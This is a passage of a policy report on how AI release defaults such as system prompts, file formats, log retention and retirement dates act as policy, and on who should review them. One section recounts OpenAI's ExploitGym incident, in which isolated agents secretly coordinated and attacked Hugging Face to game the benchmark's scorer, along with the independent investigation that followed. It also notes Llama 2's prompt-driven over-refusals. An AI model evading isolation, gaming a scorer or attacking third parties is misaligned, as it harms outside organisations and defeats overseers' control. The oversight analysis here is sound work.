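| API limits and access checks | OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers and companies in excluded regions | Yes, at any time | Fraud and resale, which led to stricter checks |
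| Model names, retirements and automatic enablement | OpenAI, Google, GitHub and others | Companies that had tested a particular model | By the provider; customers can only switch models or turn off automatic enablement | New releases and the providers' retirement schedules |
| Access to fine-tuning | OpenAI | Businesses and safety researchers | Only by OpenAI | OpenAI's view that fewer customers needed it |

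Companies acted fastest when the results were easy to see. Grok's offensive instructions of May and July 2025 each lasted less than a day, and Meta dropped its prompt the month after release. The harm from a malicious pickle file is harder to see because the model may still work normally. Security researchers had publicized the danger of pickle since at least 2011, but PyTorch kept its old loading default until 2025.

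### Four routes from setting to policy

Copying spreads a setting to people who have never dealt with the provider. Meta's prompt spread this way into other companies' software and remained there after Meta decided to drop it. Providers also rely on copying to pass license terms on to derived models, but this works less well because many developers relabel those models.

Derived models may also inherit settings from the tools people use to make them. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually had descriptions more similar to each other than to the parent's. Random changes to a copied description would produce the opposite pattern. Wording typical of automatically generated model cards also appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models but not in those of merged or compressed ones, which suggests it comes from fine-tuning software.

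A setting is hard to leave once people depend on it, as with pickle and OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Kellas and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came only as pickle files, as did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, which all have plenty of engineers who could convert the files.

Customers can also depend on several services at once. OpenAI scheduled its tool for evaluating models to shut down on November 30, 2026, 11 days before GPT-5 was due to shut down. Customers who had built tests in that tool had to move them elsewhere while they needed those tests to choose a replacement for GPT-5.

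The third route is through the evidence that a default keeps or deletes. OpenAI's deletion rule limited what the news publishers could obtain, while Anthropic introduced its retention rule to create evidence of misuse. Billing records can matter too. Facchini used them to check which models had answered in the 2025 audit, and the token counts matched for three of the four. Facchini could not check the fourth, GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. GPT-4.1 was also the only one of the four that Facchini could test again a year later.

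The fourth route is legal reference, in which a court or rule attaches consequences to a setting that a company chose for its own reasons. Llama 4's license would fail the EU's test for the open-source exemption because of a clause that affects only a few giant companies. Model names have a similar role in New York, where an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. As Facchini points out, the city regulates hiring tools in general, but an audit measures only the outputs returned under one model name on one date. The law does not require the provider to keep that model unchanged.

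### Cases that fit none of the routes well

Grok's prompt affected answers without any of these routes. xAI runs the model, so one edit changed the answers for everyone. The American and European rules on prompts attached no consequence to the 2025 edits. The edits also did not last long enough to count as policy under a test that requires a lasting effect. xAI's practice of publishing the prompt fits that test better, because users who relied on an outdated public copy could not know which instructions Grok was following.

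Request limits are the weakest case, since the published ones delay a large audit only by hours. Identity checks and regional bans exclude people for long periods, but the companies wrote them as rules for access, and an applicant who fails an ID check has no other setting to choose.

GitHub enables new models automatically, which is a true default. The default's influence depends on how many administrators left the setting on, and no figures on this are available.

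### What providers can take back

A company that hosts a model can change it for everyone overnight, or withdraw it. According to Facchini, Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, starting three days after Fable 5 came out. Smaller changes are harder to notice. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it doesn't give the dates.

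Even retirement may be final only for customers. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, so it could offer a retired model again. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Released weights are different because Meta, for example, cannot recall the copies of Llama 2 that people have downloaded. Similarly, Moonshot's stricter terms for Kimi K3 do not change the license for copies of Kimi K2 that people already have. An audit of downloaded weights can also stay accurate for longer if the organization running them keeps the same weights and settings. Facchini's theory of expiring audits therefore excludes models that organizations run themselves.

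Log deletion is an exception to this contrast between hosted and released models, because the provider can easily change the rule but cannot recover logs it has already deleted.

### Limits in software and promises in documents

Some settings take effect even if nobody has read about them. Amazon Bedrock, for example, blocks requests to Fable 5 from accounts with the wrong retention mode. A license that forbids harassment, by contrast, depends on people knowing the rule and either obeying it or facing enforcement.

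The scope of a contract can also be unclear. Chae and colleagues note that terms like "modification" and "linking" are relatively well defined for software code. A derivative work of a model might include a fine-tuned version, the model's outputs, another model trained on those outputs, or a system of agents built around the original model. A rate limit doesn't raise such questions because the server counts requests.

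Software could help people comply with some license terms. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 license clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the license conflicts they found in applications.

Providers often enforce their limits on customers with software that can block excess requests immediately, but their own promises to customers are weaker. Among the contracts Facchini examined, OpenAI's lets customers leave if the company materially reduces a service's functionality, while Google's lets the company discontinue any API at any time without liability. A customer whose model disappears early may have no remedy except to leave.

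### Whether inferior standards persist

Economists have long debated whether an early choice can trap people in an inferior standard. They call an outcome path-dependent if it depends on earlier choices as well as current conditions. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to an early typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The typewriter's makers arranged the letters partly to reduce jamming.

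When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, typists learned it on QWERTY machines. Employers then had a reason to buy those machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY even though newer designs had removed the jamming problem. David identified three causes:

- The keyboard had to match the typist's skills.
- The system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it.
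- Typists could not easily replace the training they already had.

A model by the economist Brian Arthur shows how early luck can decide such a contest. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, gives a version with two technologies, A and B. Let *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* be the number of people who have already adopted each. Someone who naturally prefers B gets these benefits:

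- from A: 8 + 0.1*n<sub>A</sub>*
- from B: 10 + 0.1*n<sub>B</sub>*

Once A leads B by more than 20 adopters, even someone who naturally prefers B gains more from A. People who naturally prefer A already choose it, so B stops gaining users. If B had happened to attract enough early users, it would have won instead.

The history of the keyboard is less clear than the model. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert considers the Navy experiments dubious. He reports that studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Either advantage might be too small to justify retraining.

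Some researchers also reject the idea that QWERTY won by accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that the layout was a creative design and part of an efficient business strategy. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that people stay stuck with a bad standard even when switching to a better one would be worthwhile.

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three kinds of path dependence, called degrees. The table adds examples from AI releases.

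| Degree | What happened | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice lasted but did no harm | The particular markers in a model's chat template |
| Second | The choice looks worse in hindsight, but people lacked the information or a worthwhile way to change it | Pickle, when few people exchanged models with strangers |
| Third | People could have obtained a better result at a worthwhile cost, but did not | Old pickle files whose owners ignored a free, working conversion |

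Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a market failure, and they doubt it is common. They argue that if a better standard exists, someone can often profit by organizing the switch.

The move to safetensors partly supports this view. Hugging Face describes pickle's danger as "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" that would become unacceptable as people shared more models. The company owns a widely used software library and the main site for sharing models, so it had a reason to organize the switch and the means to do it. Most popular new models no longer depend on pickle.

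Older models fit the theory less well, since most owners never accepted the free conversions that Casey and colleagues studied. This may be because the owner has to check the converted model, while the people who download it get most of the security benefit.

Puffert describes a larger version of this problem on British railways, which used small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-20th century. One study he cites estimated that modern wagons and equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The savings also depended on replacing a large share of the wagons at once. The old wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines.

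Converting a model file is far easier than replacing a railway's wagons, and each conversion is useful even if nobody else converts. The owners' neglect is therefore more likely than QWERTY to be an avoidable inefficiency. But it may matter less over time, because people stop using old models as better ones appear.

Path dependence can matter for reasons besides inefficiency. Puffert notes that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. A deletion rule could be reasonable overall and still deprive one side in a lawsuit of evidence. David later argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A default can likewise act as policy without being a mistake.

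### Objections to the idea that defaults become policy

Several of these settings were public policies from the start, not defaults that gradually became policy. Anthropic published its retention rule and the reasons for it, Meta and Moonshot wrote their restrictions into licenses, and OpenAI announced the closure of fine-tuning eight months before the final cutoff for new training jobs.

The objection is weaker where a company announced a setting but not its wider effects. OpenAI presented its deletion period as a privacy protection, and users had little reason to consider how it would affect a copyright case. The providers of Llama 2 and Grok did not announce policies of refusing harmless questions or promoting false claims. These effects came from instructions most users had never seen.

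A published rule can also be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI's retirement list includes 13 text models, excluding one preview model. Nine received six months' notice, while the two GPT-4o models and the two GPT-4.1 models received three months.

Another objection is that important customers can negotiate. Anthropic gave eligible businesses temporary exceptions to its retention rule, and large hosting companies can seek a separate agreement from Moonshot. If every customer who cared about a setting could change it, the default would have little power.

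Exceptions to a default protect the customer who negotiates them, who may not be the person the setting harms. Consumers could not buy zero data retention from OpenAI, and people using an app built on its API could not arrange it themselves. Exceptions can also weaken pressure for a general change, because the customers with the most bargaining power no longer need one. This did not happen in Anthropic's case, where large customers helped design an alternative that other businesses could request.

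Market pressure and cost are harder to rule out, and they probably explain much of the change in licenses. Apache 2.0 and MIT together cover 286 of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined. Where developers drop a restriction that the license requires them to keep, the original terms had less influence than the market or the developers' habits.

Cost may also explain why OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service, but the closure would matter just as much to researchers who lost access. The more serious possibility is that users would have ended up in the same position whatever the default. Ruling this out requires a comparison in which the default changes and other conditions stay much the same.

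Few of the cases allow a direct comparison of what developers do with and without a default. The tests of Llama 2 with and without Meta's prompt come close because they used the same model and questions, but they measured the model's answers, not how many developers kept the prompt. PyTorch offers some evidence about developers. Its restricted loading mode had long been optional, and when it became the default, some library maintainers had to change their code to keep old models working. Their patches show that the new default forced them to decide how to load models, which the option alone had not done, though some chose to restore the old behavior.

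## Who should review release defaults

Before release, providers should review any settings they cannot later reverse. They should log other changes automatically and review them soon afterward. Someone outside the company should check the most consequential decisions. No single reviewer can do all of this, because the people who see a setting first usually work for the company that chose it, while courts and regulators often learn of it late. American laws on advanced AI require large developers to publish safety plans, but mostly let each developer decide which model changes it has to report.

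### What each reviewer can see and do

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's engineers and safety staff | Every setting, including unreleased ones | Change or block a setting |
| Standards foundations | Public specifications and code | Change the standard |
| Hosting platforms | Uploaded files, labels and download counts | Scan files, require information, remove models |
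| Large customers | Their own contracts, requests and results | Negotiate, or buy elsewhere |
| Independent auditors | Whatever the law or the provider lets them see | Report what they find |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or must hand over | Order a company to keep or disclose data, award damages |
| Regulators | Published documents and required reports | Impose or seek fines and, under some laws, write rules |

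A provider's own staff can review a setting before anyone else knows about it, but they can miss problems in their own systems. xAI's review process did not stop someone from editing Grok's prompt at night, and Anthropic took 11 months to notice that it had turned off safety filters for its contractors. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. Employees may also be reluctant to delay a release their managers want.

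Standards foundations work in public, but they cover only a narrow range of settings. The committee that now oversees safetensors can change the format, but it can't make anyone delete old pickle files. System prompts and retention periods are less likely to get such a committee, because companies don't have to agree on them for their software to work together.

Hosting platforms could fix some problems when developers upload a model. For example, Hugging Face could refuse a model labeled as MIT-licensed that lacks the license text. But a platform that makes publishing harder may lose developers to a competitor, and it cannot see models that providers keep on their own servers.

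Large customers can get results quickly, as when more than 100 of them helped Anthropic design an alternative to its retention rule, but they have less reason to bargain for consumers or researchers. Courts can protect people with no bargaining power, but only after someone sues. When Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, the lawsuit was more than 16 months old, and the order could not restore what OpenAI had already erased.

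Independent auditors have fewer conflicts of interest than a provider's staff, but they depend heavily on the terms of their access.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

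METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three outside researchers. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another attack, or how training had produced the behavior.

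The scope of METR's investigation excluded some of the settings involved. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, from helping with cyberattacks. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

The researchers were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they spent six over three visits because OpenAI invited them back after their drafts noted gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, including some duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR estimated that the agents in the final collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both return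 visits led to significant revisions, so a two-day investigation would have produced a weaker report.

The researchers also needed exceptions to OpenAI's API settings. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute, the most that any published tier allows for GPT-6 Astra, to 400 million, and turned off filters that had interfered with their analysis. They used about $400,000 in free API credits in six days, twice what the highest published tier allows in a month. An outsider could not have done the same work without OpenAI's help, even with the transcripts.

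The researchers could not query the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of the main model's training. A statement at the front says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is more informative than having no statement, but readers still have to trust the researchers. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected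 some drafting decisions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

A fuller investigation would need much broader access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, work that could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong post about the findings, called for the kind of access that American plane crash investigators get, required by law if necessary.

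METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI granted many of the researchers' requests, but it could have refused them. The next company to have such an incident could offer two days and 285 transcripts, or no access at all.

### Whether American law reaches these settings

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Its other categories are also narrow. One, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

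The law's main requirement is a safety framework. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, applies this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A framework can meet this requirement without mentioning log retention, request limits or retirement dates.

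If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. The duty concerns changes to the framework, and a company could alter a model's system prompt every day without changing that document.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must list intended uses and general restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. But the law leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could reasonably conclude that editing a system prompt does not modify the model, because the weights stay the same.

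New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) also lets a new state office consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to require logs of changed settings without another law.

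Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and structure as close to California's and New York's. The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on January 1, 2028. The auditor will probably spend much of its time checking whether a company follows its own framework, so the audit may not cover retention periods if the framework omits them.

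Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to need an audit, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. It adds that all three laws concentrate on the most severe harms, which leaves out problems like Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions.

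The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026, comes closer to regulating settings. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include offering a new way to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. The Commerce Department would write the criteria, so developers would no longer define the term for themselves.

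| Change by a large developer | California and New York | Proposed FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new frontier model with a use policy | Transparency report lists general restrictions on use | The same |
| Release of an existing model's weights | Report only if the developer considers it a substantial modification | Report if it requires a new risk assessment |
| New access to fine-tuning | The same as for weights | The same as for weights |
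| Edit to a system prompt | Probably no report | Report only if it requires a new risk assessment |
| Shorter log retention, lower request limits or an earlier retirement date | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Closure of a fine-tuning service | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The bill would require an annual audit of whether a developer follows its framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a federally licensed organization to assess at least every six months whether the framework is good enough. If the organization found that a model change had invalidated its earlier conclusions, it would have seven days to report this.

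These reviewers would have stronger rights than the three researchers at OpenAI. Developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as reasonably necessary. The licensed organizations would have to disclose any important limits on their access. A company could still make its annual auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The bill also drops the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury to count as an incident, so a similar attack might have to be reported.

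Most models would remain outside these laws. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning example took about one-sixteenth of the computing operations set as the threshold in the California law and the federal bill. Europe's code of practice also covers only the most capable models and does not require a new evaluation when a prompt changes.

### Better records of changes

For open-weight models, Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to improve on model cards. Of the 500 popular models they examined, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone had tested it. The amount of safety-related language depended mostly on the developer. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation.

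The proposed card would describe the models and synthetic data that influenced a model, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it performed in safety tests. It should also list the settings used in those tests. Such a card would have shown Llama 2 developers that Meta's published results no longer matched its default code.

Model cards suit downloadable weights because the weights do not change after release. They work less well when people fine-tune a model and publish the result with an automatically generated card. Hosting platforms could automatically fill in the original model's name, but not new test results.

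Records for models behind an API need to be updated when the models change. Facchini proposes identifying the exact version in every response, but this would not reveal a change to the system prompt. Providers could therefore also include a hash of the system prompt, a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one word produces a different hash, but nobody can recover the original text from a well-designed hash.

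With such a record, customers could see that a prompt had changed without learning what it said. Anyone with a leaked prompt could also check whether it was the one in use. The software would have to calculate the hash from the instructions that reach the model, leaving out parts that change automatically, such as the current date in Llama 3.1's template.

A hash shows only that something changed, so providers would also need a public log that explains each change. They should generate the entries automatically, since the files that xAI copied by hand were incomplete.

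Auditors can also use these records to decide when to repeat a test. Repeating a large audit after every edit would be expensive. The loan audit described earlier costs $3,750 at OpenAI's standard prices, so running it for each of the three prompt changes xAI made in one week would cost $11,250. Auditors could spend far less by asking a few hundred standard questions after each change and saving full audits for bigger changes. But a test finds only the problems it is designed to detect, so an audit of loan decisions would not have discovered that Grok was praising Hitler.

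### A tiered procedure

This report combines these proposals into one procedure, described below, that depends on whether a provider can undo the effects of a change. The procedure is not an existing standard.

| Type of change | Examples | Before it takes effect | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Releasing weights and anything packaged with them; deleting logs that could be evidence | Tests and a written review by people outside the release team, plus an outside reviewer at the largest providers | Publish the decision and the reasons |
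| Reversible | Editing a prompt or filter; changing request limits; redirecting a model name | Automatic log entry and a short standard test | Review within a week, with a full retest if the results have changed |
| Reversible and urgent | Removing an instruction that is causing harm | Automatic log entry | Test and review within three days |

The reviewers of an irreversible change would answer four questions in writing:

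1. Who will be unable to change this setting?
2. What would happen under the most plausible alternative?
3. Will any evidence disappear?
4. Did the provider test the model with the settings that people will receive?

Llama 2's release is a useful test of the procedure because its system prompt looked easy to reverse, but copies remained in other people's software after Meta dropped it. Anything packaged with released weights counts as irreversible under the procedure, so Meta would have had to review the prompt before releasing it.

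To answer the second question, Meta would have had to compare the model's answers with and without the prompt. The later test that found the prompt doubled refusals of safe questions used only 500 answers, so Meta could easily have run a similar one before release. With that result, it would probably have made the prompt optional from the start. Reviewers would have been less likely to predict how the prompt would interact with fine-tuning, which researchers reported in 2024.

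Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 show how the urgent category would apply. xAI could have removed the instructions immediately, and the software would have recorded what was removed and when. On July 12, xAI added an instruction similar to one it had deleted three days earlier. That change was not urgent, so the procedure would have required xAI to test it first.

The procedure might not have prevented the original failure. A code update had brought back old instructions, and a hash of the full text would have exposed the change even if nobody had edited the main prompt file. But Grok's hate speech partly echoed earlier posts in the same threads, so a short test would have missed it unless it included hostile conversations.

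### Objections

Reviews could delay urgent fixes. The urgent category avoids this for hosted models, though a provider could call every change urgent. The log would at least let an auditor count how often the provider did so. Fixes to open-weight models are harder to expedite because releasing corrected weights is irreversible. If the flawed version is already public, a reviewer could approve the correction once it proved safer than that version, without waiting for a complete assessment.

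Companies also worry about trade secrets, with some reason, since researchers have reconstructed part of a commercial model through its API. Hashes and confidential reviews can reduce how much a company has to publish. The harder problem is who decides what counts as a secret. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents if they describe the redactions, give reasons and keep the originals for five years. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers by letting a federal official inspect the unredacted assessment and decide whether the developer had removed too much.

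Small developers could struggle with the cost of reviews. The state laws and the federal bill apply their most demanding requirements only to large companies. A cosponsor argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that this limit protects startups. But a small developer's model can have many users, and a volunteer's mistake can spread as widely as Meta's. Hosting platforms could reduce the burden by offering standard tests and filling in records automatically. Whether a model needs a full outside review could then depend on how many people use it and how much harm it could do, as well as on the developer's revenue.

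Industry-designed procedures may also displace public oversight. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law states only general requirements, companies' own documents gradually become the standard. For example, the European bodies responsible for technical standards under the AI Act missed their August 2025 deadline, which left providers to work out what compliance meant. The article also cites the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. A published standard for acceptable error rates might have forced an earlier correction, but none existed.

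Just Security proposes judging a rule by whether a regulator can measure a company against anything besides its own choices. California's framework requirement does poorly on this test because each developer writes the plan it must follow. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it would set federal minimum requirements and let reviewers call a framework inadequate, although the reviewers would propose their own methods for the government to approve.

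The tiered procedure would have the same weakness if providers could decide which changes were irreversible. A regulator should therefore define the categories, check a sample of the logs, and have the power to order a review that the provider did not think necessary.
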